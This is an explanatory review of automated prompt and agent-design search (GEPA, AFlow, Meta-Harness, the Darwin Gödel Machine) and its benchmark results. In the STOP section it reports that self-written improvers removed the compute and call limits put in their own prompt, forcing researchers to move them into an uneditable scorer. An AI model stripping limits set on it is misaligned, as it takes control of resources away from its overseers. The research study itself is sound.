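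The scorer's comments can make it much easier to tell which step caused a failure. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, the scorer lists the relevant articles that the pipeline has still not found after each search. This is close to having labels for every step. The planning assistant would get such comments only if someone marked which council documents each old question requires. If the engineer supplies only a score, DSPy's version of GEPA gives the proposer a single sentence stating that score.

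On HotpotQA, GEPA rewrote the prompt for the pipeline's second search. The prompt originally asked only for a query based on the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA expanded it to several hundred words, adding that the first search often covers only one of the things the question involves and that the second should look for the missing one. For instance, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question asks about the wider region, the query should name the region. With this and GEPA's other revised prompts, the pipeline's score with GPT-4.1 mini rose from 38% to 69%.

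The test on three tasks is a weak filter. If both versions have a 50% chance of success on each task, a useless revision passes about a third of the time. A revision that raises the true success rate from 50% to 70% passes only slightly more than half the time. The proposer has just read the failures on those three tasks, so the revision may also fit them too closely. The test still saves money, because running every revision on 300 validation tasks would use up the budget quickly.

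### Choosing which candidate to revise

Always revising the candidate with the best average can trap the search. Suppose the pool contains three pipelines, and each has tried the same four validation tasks:

| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

A rule that selects only the candidate with the best average would keep B and discard C. C has the worst average, but it is the only candidate that solves task 4, so its prompts may contain a lesson that B's prompts lack.

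For each task, GEPA lists the candidates with the best score. A and B tie for the best score on tasks 1 and 2, B alone has the best score on task 3, and C alone has the best score on task 4. GEPA then removes every candidate that another one dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. B dominates A, so GEPA removes A. No candidate dominates C. B appears on three lists and C on one, so GEPA picks B for the next revision with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4. The "PA" in GEPA comes from "Pareto frontier", the economists' term for a set of options that nothing else dominates.

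*Beneath the Surface* (2026) points out that this can preserve specialists that an average would hide. It can also preserve lucky candidates. GEPA runs each candidate only once on each validation task, so C may have solved task 4 by chance. If so, the search would waste some rollouts on C's descendants, but it would be unlikely to return C because the final choice depends on the average.

Agrawal and colleagues compared this rule with always revising the best candidate, using the open model Qwen3-8B on four tasks. GEPA's rule averaged 61.3%, compared with 54.9% for the simpler rule. In one of their examples, the simpler rule produced an improvement at once, but none of the remaining attempts improved on it.

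An optional step, called merge, combines two candidates directly. Suppose B and C both descend from a pipeline that solved none of the four tasks. B has a new prompt for searching, and C has a new prompt for checking answers. Merge builds a pipeline with both new prompts, which might solve all four tasks. If the same prompt has changed in both candidates, merge uses the version from the candidate with the higher overall score. Merge requires that the two candidates share an ancestor, that neither descends from the other, and that neither scores worse overall than the ancestor.

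In the experiments, GEPA could merge at most five times per run. On the same four tasks, merging raised the average for GPT-4.1 mini from 67.0% to 68.7% but lowered the average for Qwen3-8B from 61.3% to 57.6%. On one task, Qwen3-8B with merging scored almost 9 points below the unoptimized pipeline. Agrawal and colleagues blame the timing of the merges, which they had not adjusted for each model.

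### Comparison with reinforcement learning

The main rival to GEPA is reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights. Agrawal and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that runs the same task several times and compares the scores. A rollout with score $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average score in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Training then makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the rollouts in a group fail equally, the advantages are zero and GRPO learns nothing from them. GEPA can still read the records and look for the cause, which is one reason that *Dual-Loop Agent Specialization* (2026) gives for its needing so few samples.

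*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2026), in the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports that its method beat GRPO by an average of 6 percentage points over six tasks, and by up to 19 points on a single task. The July 2025 version reported an average lead of 10 points over four tasks. The average fell because the later version added two sets of mathematics problems, AIME 2025 and LiveBench-Math. GRPO did better on AIME, and the change in the average implies that it led by about 2 points on average across the two sets. Both sets use a single prompt, so the optimizer doesn't have to work out which step caused an error. GEPA's advantage over GRPO therefore comes from the four pipelines with several prompts.

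The table gives the results for these four tasks with Qwen3-8B. In HoVer, the pipeline must find the Wikipedia articles relevant to a claim. In IFBench, the test of precise constraints, the pipeline answers in one call and rewrites the answer in another. PUPA measures how well a pipeline can use an untrusted outside model without revealing private information.

| Task | Starting prompts | MIPROv2 | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts to its best result | Of these, training |
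|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3% | 55.3% | 43.3% | 62.3% | 6,438 | 737 |
| HoVer | 35.3% | 47.3% | 38.7% | 52.3% | 6,858 | 558 |
| IFBench | 36.9% | 36.2% | 35.9% | 38.6% | 678 | 79 |
| PUPA | 80.8% | 81.6% | 86.7% | 91.9% | 2,157 | 269 |

GEPA's lead on HotpotQA is far too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test questions. But GRPO gained only one point there after 24,000 rollouts, which suggests that it was a weak baseline in this setting. It used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. It also received only scores, while GEPA's feedback also identified the missing articles. Agrawal and colleagues tried several settings for GRPO by hand and recommend more careful tuning. They note that earlier studies typically used between 100,000 and 512,000 rollouts when training all the weights. They expect weight training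 to do better than prompt optimization when data and rollouts are plentiful. In one check on a simpler version of HoVer with two searches, GRPO trained all the weights, and GEPA kept a similar lead.

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with MIPROv2, giving both nearly the same number of rollouts. GEPA's average lead over the six tasks was about 7 percentage points. The margin of over 10 points in the ICLR abstract describes individual tasks, such as AIME 2025, where the lead was 12 points. GEPA changes only instructions, so this result reverses the earlier finding that demonstrations were often essential. Agrawal and colleagues mainly credit newer models, which are better at following instructions and analysing their own errors. Some of the lead may also come from the scorer's comments, since MIPROv2 learns only from scores. Chen's results with plain APE also suggest that the gain does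 not always come from the elaborate search.

### Where the rollouts went

The claim of "up to 35 times fewer rollouts" comes from IFBench alone, where GEPA reached its best prompts after 678 rollouts and GRPO used 24,000. On that task, GRPO scored a point below the starting prompts, and GEPA gained 1.7 points, less than the standard error of about 2.8 points for a score on 294 test questions. On the two tasks with the longest searches, HotpotQA and HoVer, the ratio of GRPO's rollouts to GEPA's was less than 4.

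The comparison also counts GEPA's rollouts only until it finds its best prompts, but counts all of GRPO's. Someone running GEPA does not know in advance when the best prompts will appear, so they have to run the rest of the search too. Whole GEPA runs averaged 3,936 rollouts over the six tasks, about a sixth of GRPO's number, which is a better summary of the saving than the factor of 35.

Only about 10% of the rollouts in the table were on training tasks, and the rest were for validation. On IFBench, 599 of the 678 rollouts were for validation, roughly two passes through the 300 tasks. One of those passes scored the starting pipeline, so the best prompts must have been the first or second revision that GEPA accepted.

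Agrawal and colleagues take the high share of validation as evidence that GEPA learns even more efficiently than the totals suggest, since the proposer never reads the validation rollouts. Excluding those, it learned from just 79 rollouts on IFBench. But validation determines which candidates GEPA revises and which one it returns, so a user cannot leave it out. A smaller validation set would require fewer rollouts, but its scores would be noisier. Agrawal and colleagues leave that trade-off to future work.

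GRPO's count, by contrast, excludes validation. Its 24,000 rollouts all come from training, which took 500 steps of 48 rollouts each, but the researchers also tested the model every 20 steps. On a task with 300 validation examples, those 25 tests would add 7,500 rollouts. Counting validation for both methods would therefore make GEPA look somewhat better. Rollouts are only a rough measure of compute, since GRPO also computes gradients and GEPA made between 17 and 92 calls to the proposer per run. GEPA's searches with GPT-4.1 mini cost $86 in total for all six tasks, which a small company or a single engineer could afford.

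### Memorized details, weights and code

GEPA instructs the proposer to write every niche or domain-specific fact about the task into the new prompt. This can capture useful rules, but it also encourages the proposer to copy details of particular tasks. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA revised an agent's prompt in two phases on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195, mostly with lessons listed under the names of individual tasks. Some of the text appeared to contain details of the first set of tasks, and what GEPA had learned from them worsened performance on later tasks.

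*P^2O* (2026) argues the opposite, that GEPA finds real strategies, because a memorized answer will not help on separate validation tasks and so the search will discard it. This is only partly convincing. GEPA judges a prompt as a whole, so a prompt with one good rule and ten useless facts can still score higher than other prompts. The protection also disappears if the engineer supplies no validation set, because the version in DSPy then uses the training tasks for validation too.

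Memorization is harmless for some uses. An engineer who only wants solutions to a fixed list of problems can give GEPA the same list for training and validation and keep the best output for each problem. Agrawal and colleagues tried this on kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip, and describe their results as preliminary. On an AMD processor, GPT-4o's kernels used an average of 4.25% of the chip's capacity for vector calculations, even after up to ten rounds of corrections. GEPA raised the average to 30.52%. A single prompt from the same search reached 26.85%, so most of the gain came from advice that applied to many kernels.

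Prompt search can also be part of weight training, in which case the model is no longer frozen. The system in *P^2O* uses GEPA to find prompts that help with hard problems, then trains the model until it can solve them without those prompts. It scored 21.5 points higher than GRPO alone on AIME 2024 and 11 points higher on AIME 2025. The system in *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) runs a round of GEPA after every six steps of reinforcement learning.

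GEPA can edit a harness's code as well as its prompts, with mixed results so far. In one experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in *Beneath the Surface*, the winning harness included changes to how the agent ran shell commands. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, the version of GEPA that could edit code failed to produce a valid candidate in the first phase, even with GPT-5.5 as the proposer.

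## Search over agent designs written as code

GEPA usually rewords a pipeline's prompts without changing its structure. If the planning assistant's document search finds nothing, better wording in the answering prompt will not supply the missing by-law. When the candidate is a program, the proposer can change the pipeline's steps. It can add a second search with broader terms, send questions about deadlines to the council's calendar, or store past answers in a file and look them up later. The proposer can therefore vary control flow, memory, retrieval, tools and the number of model calls.

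Searching over code causes new problems. A reworded prompt almost always runs, but a rewritten program may crash or loop forever. A program can also raise its accuracy by calling the model ten times and taking a vote, so a search that ignores cost may return something too expensive to use. The search also executes code that no person has read. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), who presented an early search of this kind in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, ran the generated code in isolated containers and inspected it by hand.

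### How much the search can change

Hu and colleagues let the proposer write any Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. Python can express any computation, so the search space contains every agent that a program could implement, including the best one. This breadth alone helps little, because a search that tests 30 programs covers almost none of the space. Their practical arguments for using code are stronger. Language models have learned from huge amounts of code, so they start with reasonable ideas about what to write, and they can build on existing software. Engineers can also read the resulting code.

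A narrower search space makes a working design easier to find. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) supplies seven building blocks called operators. One samples several answers from the model and combines them, another reviews and revises an answer, and another tests generated code. The proposer writes the prompts and the code that connects the operators, while the choice of model, its randomness setting and its output format stay fixed. One of the operators is a plain model call with any prompt, so the proposer can still build a new component from scratch.

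Other systems represent an agent as a graph, in which each node is a model call and each link passes text from one call to another. They search over which links to keep. Ten nodes in a fixed order have 45 possible links, so there are about 35 trillion possible graphs, nearly all of which will run. Hu and colleagues describe GPTSwarm as adjusting the links by reinforcement learning. Simple graphs handle conditional logic poorly. An instruction such as "if the search finds nothing, try again with broader terms" takes two lines of Python but is awkward to express in a graph without loops. *FlowScout* (2026) uses a richer graph with separate nodes for model calls and tool calls, and links that carry control as well as data.

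Designers can also combine these approaches. *HierFlow* (2026) divides a task into subtasks and runs a small tree search for the code of each one, so each search has fewer options to cover. *AgentFactory* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the proposer choose the model, the fine-tuning data and the learning rate along with the workflow code, so the model is not frozen and the search uses part of its compute for training.

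### An archive of earlier agents

*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) reduces many of these searches to a short loop. Let $A$ be the archive of agents tested so far, with their scores. In round $t$ the program computes

$$f_t \sim \Pi\big(\cdot \mid \varphi(A)\big), \qquad s_t = \mathrm{eval}(f_t)$$

and adds the pair $(f_t, s_t)$ to $A$. Here $\Pi$ is the proposer, $f_t$ is the new agent and $s_t$ is its score. The function $\varphi$ selects the part of the archive that the proposer sees. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from changes to $\varphi$.

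In Meta Agent Search, by Hu and colleagues, a "meta-agent" proposes new agents based on an archive of earlier agents and their scores. The archive can start with well-known hand-designed agents. The researchers supply a framework of fewer than 100 lines with basic functions such as calling a model. In each round, the meta-agent describes a new idea, writes the code and checks twice whether the design is new. The program then tests the agent on validation tasks. If the code fails, the meta-agent has up to five attempts to repair it. The new agent then enters the archive even if it scores poorly.

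The AI system is instructed to design interesting agents as well as good ones, because a weak agent may contain a useful part. This happened in a search on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids. The third agent generated several answers, refined them and combined the best, and many later designs reused that pattern. Rounds 5, 11 and 12 each produced an idea for criticizing the answers, without an immediate jump in the score. The best agent combined all three and solved 13.7% of the test puzzles, against 8.0% for the best hand-designed agent.

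GPT-4 wrote the agents, which ran on GPT-3.5, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The table shows results on the other four benchmarks, with OPRO's search over prompts for comparison.

| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | OPRO | Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (F1, out of 100) | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Mathematics in several languages | 39.0% | 30.6% | 53.4% |
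| Questions on many subjects | 65.9% | 67.6% | 69.6% |
| Graduate-level science | 31.6% | 32.9% | 34.6% |

The mathematics row is the best evidence for searching over code. In the best hand-designed agent for mathematics, several copies of the model debate the answer. OPRO, which changes only the prompt, scored 8 points below that agent, and Meta Agent Search, which changes the procedure, scored 14 points above it. The differences in the last two rows are too small to support a conclusion, because each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer many of these questions, and a better procedure cannot supply that knowledge.

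The ARC agents also worked with other models. One solved 48.3% of the puzzles with Claude Sonnet, compared with 39.3% for the best hand-designed agent. Hu and colleagues chose the agents for this comparison by their GPT-3.5 scores on the test puzzles, so the earlier figure of 13.7% is probably a little too high. The Claude result is less affected because Claude's random errors differ from GPT-3.5's.

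Hu and colleagues also noted that anyone with paid access to a model can program such a search without owning expensive chips. One reason they gave for publishing was to let other people know how accessible the method was.

### A tree of workflows

Meta Agent Search keeps its history as a flat list. Zhang and colleagues argued that the list becomes less useful as it grows, because the proposer's input gets longer and information is lost. Their method, AFlow, instead keeps a tree in which each node is a complete workflow and each branch is a single change, such as a new operator or a revised prompt. AFlow adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to explore mainly the moves that have led to good results.

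In each round, the program picks a workflow from the tree. It gives a language model that workflow, logs of the workflow's answers, and a list of the changes already tried on it and whether each one helped. The model proposes one more change, and the program runs the new workflow five times on the validation problems. The program then records the result with the parent workflow, so that the model will receive it if the search returns to that parent.

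The program picks workflow $i$ from a shortlist of $n$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{\lambda}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{e^{\alpha(s_i - s_{\max})}}{\sum_{j} e^{\alpha(s_j - s_{\max})}}$$

where $s_i$ is its score, $s_{\max}$ is the highest score, $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.4$. Suppose three workflows score 90, 88 and 80 points out of 100. The program picks them with probabilities of about 61%, 31% and 8%. Without the term $\lambda/n$, the weakest would have a chance of only about 1%. The shortlist always includes the initial blank workflow, so the search can start again if every current design is a dead end.

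In a search on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics benchmark, for example, the model added a reviewer in round 5 that changed answers without any reasoning of its own, and accuracy fell. In round 14 it added a step that rephrased each problem, but the rephrasing overemphasized discounts, and accuracy fell again. The changes were on separate branches, so later rounds could build on the successful ones without inheriting these mistakes.

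Zhang and colleagues ran the workflows on GPT-4o-mini and averaged the results over six benchmarks. AFlow scored 80.3%, compared with 76.0% for the best hand-designed method, in which the model generates five answers and the final one is chosen by vote. The largest gain was about 10 points, on a set of programming problems. On GSM8K, a plain call to the model already scored 92.7%, while AFlow scored 93.5% with its ready-made operators and 93.1% without them. These three scores are within a point of each other, so the experiment can't show how much the operators help.

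The paper's comparison with Meta Agent Search is less convincing. Meta Agent Search averaged only 67.2% in the paper's tests, below the 72.8% of a plain call to the model. The original method can begin with simple agents in its archive, so a successful run should at least return one of those. The low score may reflect this particular run more than the difference between storing designs in a list and storing them in a tree.

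AFlow's choice of validation problems also limits what it can discover. It runs the blank workflow five times and keeps the problems on which the scores vary most, because a small improvement can change the result on these. But this drops any problem that the blank workflow fails every time, so a workflow that solved such a problem would get no credit for it during the search.

*Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) ran AFlow on its own tasks for up to 20 rounds, at a cost of about $44.

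### Access to the full record

Hu and colleagues recognized that scores alone leave out most of what happens in a test, and suggested that future meta-agents read the running logs. Lee and colleagues built Meta-Harness around this idea. The proposer, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, uses ordinary command-line tools to search the saved code, scores and traces. A trace records each prompt, tool call, output and change to memory. Because the proposer chooses what to read, $\varphi$ is no longer a fixed rule.

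In each round, the agent inspects the record, infers what went wrong and writes one or more new harnesses. A short test checks that each harness loads and can handle a few examples. A separate program then scores those that pass and saves the results. In the search on command-line tasks, about 41% of the files the agent read were earlier code, 40% were traces and only 6% were score summaries.

Before the search, people still write the first harnesses, choose the tasks and give the agent a page of instructions about where to save its work, what to optimize and which files it must not change. Lee and colleagues found that improving these instructions had more effect than changing the number of rounds or candidates. They recommend refining the instructions over several trial runs of three to five rounds each. A full search then takes a few hours.

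To find out which information mattered, the researchers limited what the proposer could see in a text classification task. The table gives the harnesses' accuracy on the search set.

| Information from earlier candidates | Median candidate | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| None (independent attempts) | 34.0% | 44.2% |
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
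| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

Without traces, the search did no better than independent attempts from the same starting point. A trace can show whether the harness retrieved the wrong examples or the model misread the right ones, which a low score cannot. Summaries did not help, probably because the model that wrote them had to guess which details would matter later. In the planning assistant, a summary might say that "some answers cited outdated rules", while the trace would show that the assistant's search ranked a repealed by-law above its replacement, which points to the line of code that needs changing.

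The size of the effect is less certain than it appears from the table. Each row seems to come from one search, and the candidates in a search build on one another, so a single good idea early on could raise the whole median. Lee and colleagues also gave three existing optimizers the same number of evaluations. The best harness any of them produced scored 45.6%, barely more than the best independent attempt. GEPA's best scored 40.2%, but GEPA is mainly meant for improving prompts.

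### One discovered harness

In the classification task, the model receives labelled examples one at a time, and the harness decides what to store and what to show the model when a new case arrives. Lee and colleagues used an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, and three datasets. Depending on the dataset, the model had to choose among 215 criminal charges for a described case, 22 diseases for a list of symptoms, or 180 sets of chemical ingredients for a molecule. The search ran for 20 rounds and tested 40 harnesses, fewer than the usual 60.

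The winning harness makes a single model call, with a prompt in three parts. Suppose a new case describes a man who snatched a phone from a woman's hand and ran. The prompt would contain:

- a list of all the possible charges
- for each charge seen so far, the past case most similar to the new one
- pairs of past cases that closely resemble each other but led to different charges, such as a snatching charged as theft beside one charged as robbery because the thief pushed the victim

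The harness measures similarity by shared words, giving rare words more weight. None of these parts is new. The pairs probably help by drawing attention to the detail that separates two easily confused charges, which a list of similar cases might obscure.

This harness averaged 48.6% on the test set, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the best earlier harness. ACE is a hand-designed system that has the model write and revise its own notes. It used 50,800 tokens of added context, while the new harness used 11,400. Putting all the labelled examples in the prompt scored 40.8%, so ACE's notes were barely better than the examples themselves on these datasets. The new harness scored 16 points higher than ACE on criminal charges and 9 points higher on diseases, but 2 points lower on chemistry.

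The search also found a harness that adds much less context, only about 1,400 tokens. The model first makes a draft prediction from five similar examples. The harness then retrieves five more examples with the predicted label and five with other labels, and prompts the model to keep or change its answer. This harness averaged 40.1%, within a point of ACE.

Lee and colleagues then tried the winning harness on nine classification datasets that the search had not used. It averaged 73.1%, against 70.2% for ACE and 69.6% for a prompt with 32 examples. The lead is smaller, but unseen datasets are a better test of whether the idea is useful in general. ACE was 7 points ahead on one of the nine, which involves identifying numbers in financial filings.

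### Olympiad problems

For mathematics, the harness could consult a collection of more than 500,000 problems with worked solutions. The researchers removed problems that matched the test set. Over 40 rounds, the search tested 109 harnesses on 250 olympiad-level problems.

The selected program uses keywords to sort each problem into combinatorics, geometry, number theory or everything else, then retrieves examples differently for each group. For combinatorics, it finds 20 candidates, removes near-duplicates and picks three by similarity and difficulty. For geometry, it supplies one hard problem and the two closest matches. The proposer had combined the geometry part of one earlier harness with the combinatorics part of another, much like GEPA's merge step.

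On 200 new problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, this harness raised the accuracy of five models by an average of 4.7 percentage points compared with no retrieval. Lee and colleagues describe all five models as held out, but they had used one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, to select the harness. Without that model, the average gain is slightly higher, at about 5.1 points, so the mistake does not weaken the result.

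The comparison with simpler retrieval is more damaging. A standard keyword search gained 3.4 points over no retrieval. Retrieving five examples by similarity of meaning gained 4.0 points, though it slightly hurt two of the models. Most of the 4.7-point improvement therefore came from retrieving worked solutions at all, and the researchers had built that retrieval into the task. The search itself added about a point, and with 200 problems a difference that small could easily be chance.

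### Command-line tasks

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a command-line benchmark of 89 difficult tasks that an agent must complete without help. The search started from two hand-built harnesses, Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA, and ran for ten rounds. The agent's notes show in unusual detail how it used the record.

Terminus-KIRA scored 64.4% in the search's own tests. The first new harness removed stray markers from the terminal output, and the second simplified the procedure for declaring a task finished. Both also added an instruction to clean up at the end, and they scored 58.9% and 57.8%. The agent concluded that this shared instruction had lowered the scores by leading the model to delete files the task still needed. It restored the old prompt but kept the fix for the markers, and the score rose to 63.3%. Three more attempts to change the control logic or the prompt also failed.

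The agent's seventh attempt was the best candidate in the search. It kept the existing logic and added about 80 lines of code to run a single command before the model's first turn. The command lists the working directory, available files, programming languages, package managers and memory. The harness puts this list in the first prompt, which saves the model the two to four turns it would otherwise use to explore its environment.

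Lee and colleagues present this sequence as evidence of causal reasoning. The reasoning is sensible, but the scores barely support it. All four scores are multiples of 1/90, which suggests 90 runs per candidate. If so, the first three candidates scored five, six and one runs below the baseline, and chance could explain all three differences. In a separate search, an 18-point gain had been attributed to an instruction against cleaning up, so the agent may still have been right about the cause.

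The final harness scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, against 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA. ForgeCode, another hand-built harness, has a reported score of 81.8%, but Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that score from the public code. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the new harness scored 37.6%, 2.1 points above the best earlier result.

These results need more caution than the others because the search and the final measurement used the same 89 tasks. Lee and colleagues argue that this is normal practice on a public leaderboard and that splitting such a small benchmark would leave too few tasks to learn from. They also checked the code for details of particular tasks, which can catch memorized answers but can't correct for choosing a candidate that did well on these tasks by chance. The lead of 1.7 points over Terminus-KIRA amounts to one or two tasks.

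In a later experiment, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Turbo Harness*, ran Meta-Harness with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a newer version of the benchmark and held back 44 tasks from the search for testing. The harness it found scored 50.5% on those tasks, compared with 52.3% for Terminus-KIRA, so the search had no detectable advantage over careful manual work. This does not refute the original result, because both the model and the benchmark version had changed, but it is a better guide to what an engineer should expect on new tasks.

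### A different harness for each task

The purpose of *Turbo Harness* was to remove another limitation, the use of one harness for every task. If $r(H, x)$ is the average score of harness $H$ on task $x$, then

$$\max_{H}\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[r(H,x)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{H}\, r(H,x)\Big]$$

The left side is the score of the best single harness, and the right side is the score if each task had its own best harness. The planning assistant may need only one look at the calendar to answer a question about a deadline, but several searches and a careful check to answer one about a listed building. A single harness used for both will do unnecessary work on the first or too little on the second.

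Running a full search for every task would take far too much computation. In *Turbo Harness*, Zhang and colleagues reuse the record of a completed Meta-Harness search. A language model condenses the record into a playbook of changes that helped or failed, with the conditions for each. A small model with 9 billion parameters reads the playbook, the best harness and the new task, and writes a patch. If the patch does not work, the system uses the original harness. The researchers train the small model by reinforcement learning and keep the model that does the task frozen.

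They tested the parts separately on 50 software problems, using Claude Haiku 4.5 to solve them. Meta-Harness alone solved 50.7%, the untrained editor with the playbook solved 50.0%, and the trained editor without the playbook solved 49.3%. The trained editor with the playbook solved 64.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 61.3% as the editor without special training, so a strong general model can apply the lessons of an earlier search almost as well as the trained editor. The method can also save compute. With Gemini 3.7 Flash on the same problems, the success rate rose from 70.7% to 88.0% and the average number of steps fell from 23.1 to 8.7, although these figures leave out the compute used for the original search and for training the editor.

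### A list of unsolved problems

In *ADIAS*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) question whether a proposer can make good use of a raw archive. Their system keeps the archive but adds a list of recurring failures, like a software team's bug list. Each entry records the evidence for the failure, its priority, the fixes already tried and their results. When a failure disappears, the system marks it as tentatively fixed, and it confirms the fix only after two consecutive evaluations without the failure. If the failure returns, the system reopens the entry.

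ADIAS also uses the list to choose which agent to revise next. AFlow favours high-scoring workflows, but ADIAS may choose a lower-scoring agent that has made progress on the problem the revision targets. Each revision changes at most three components, so that the system can match each effect to the change that caused it.

An example from a crafting game shows why this can help. The game rejected "get quartz" because the command needed a quantity, as in "get 1 quartz". A version of the system with only the raw archive kept revising the prompts and command selection of two high-scoring agents, but it never found this error. The full system identified the failed command as a recurring problem and added code to correct it.

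On three benchmarks, replacing ADIAS's list of problems with a raw archive cut the average score from 88.8 to 52.7. This seems to contradict Lee and colleagues' finding that full traces are the most valuable information. However, ADIAS begins with a web search for advice about the task and stores what it finds in the list, so part of the drop may come from losing that advice. Leaving out only the web search lowered the score by 15.9 points.

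The proposer's ability probably explains more of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, while Jiang and colleagues used the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash both to design the agents and to run them. The search was also short, at ten rounds. A proposer that struggles to find the relevant lines in a large archive should benefit more from an organized list. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other models on a customer-service benchmark, ADIAS's lead over Meta-Harness shrank from 37.5 points to between 12.5 and 21.9. This supports the explanation only weakly because, judging by the scores, the test set had about 32 tasks.

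It is less clear whether restricting the search helps a weaker proposer. Jiang and colleagues included Agentic Harness Engineering, which edits only predefined components of a harness. It averaged 53.9 over five benchmarks, while Meta-Harness, which could change any of the code, averaged 40.0. A simple hand-built agent scored 52.2. The freedom to change any of the code does not by itself explain Meta-Harness's low score, because ADIAS can also change any of the code and scored 78.4, and DGM-Hyperagents, which can even rewrite the procedure that proposes its changes, scored 62.6.

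## Agents that modify themselves, and searches aimed at training code

In Meta-Harness, Claude Code writes the last candidate with the same model and tools it used for the first. The search builds up a record of what worked, but Claude Code gets no better at improving candidates. To get around this limit, an agent can edit its own code, including the code it uses to make edits, or a search can edit the code that trains the next model.

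| Loop | What can compound | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed improver edits another agent | The stock of useful designs | The improver, the weights and the scorer |
| An agent edits its own code | The stock of designs and the agent's skill at editing | The weights, the scorer and usually the rule for choosing what to edit |
| A search edits the code that trains the next model | The ability of the next model, which can then propose better edits | The scorer and the supply of chips |

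Suppose a coding agent adds a date filter to the council's planning assistant. This improves the assistant but not the coding agent. If the coding agent gives itself a better tool for searching logs, all its later edits may improve. If it makes training cheaper for the model inside it, the developer can afford a better model, and the next coding agent will be more capable from the start. Each loop is limited by the parts that stay fixed. A frozen model can only write edits within its ability, and a fixed number of chips can only run a limited number of experiments.

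### An improver applied to itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built an early self-editing system around GPT-4. Their improver $I$ is a short program that takes a solution $s$, a scoring function $u$ and a language model $L$, and returns a solution that should score higher. The first version asks the model for several improved solutions and returns the best. Because the improver is itself a piece of code, it can also be the solution that needs improving:

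$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L), \qquad \hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big)$$

The second formula defines the score $\hat{u}$ of an improver as the average score of the solutions it produces for a set of tasks $D$. In round $t$, the previous improver therefore rewrites itself and selects rewrites that do better on those tasks.

The main task was a puzzle in which a program had to work out which bits in ten-bit strings determined the strings' labels, although some of the labels were wrong. GPT-4 wrote improvers that used beam search, genetic algorithms and other known search methods, and the average score on new puzzles rose over the first three rounds. With GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral, the average score fell. Self-editing compounds mistakes as readily as improvements, so the loop helps only if the model is capable enough.

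Zelikman and colleagues also tested one of the better improvers produced by four rounds of self-editing on five tasks it had not seen. It beat the first version on all five. The score rose from 58.7% to 74.2% on a standard problem of dividing a network in two to cut as many links as possible, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem of assigning facilities to locations.

In an early design, the researchers put limits on running time and model calls in the improver's own prompt, but later versions of the improver removed them. The researchers then moved the limits into the scoring function, which the improver could read but not edit.

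### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a system built on a language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes all three creators of Meta Agent Search, replaced the proof with a test on a coding benchmark. The system is a coding agent that edits its own code, and the team assumes that getting better at coding also makes an agent better at editing itself.

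The archive starts with one simple agent, a frozen model with a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting files. Each iteration then has five steps:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and writes a request for one new feature.
3. The parent adds that feature to a copy of its own code.
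4. The program tests the new agent on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code. On the main benchmark, the strongest agents go on to a total of 200 tasks.
5. The new agent enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score is low.

An agent with score $\alpha$ and $n$ working children becomes a parent with probability proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

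The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents that the search has rarely tried to improve. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. An agent that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to pick the lower-scoring agent.

The self-editing is only partial. The agent can rewrite the code that carries out a change, but o1 chooses which change to make, following fixed instructions, and the agent can't edit the archive or the selection rule. Zhang and colleagues used o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available to them, but they see no fundamental obstacle to letting the agent diagnose its own failures.

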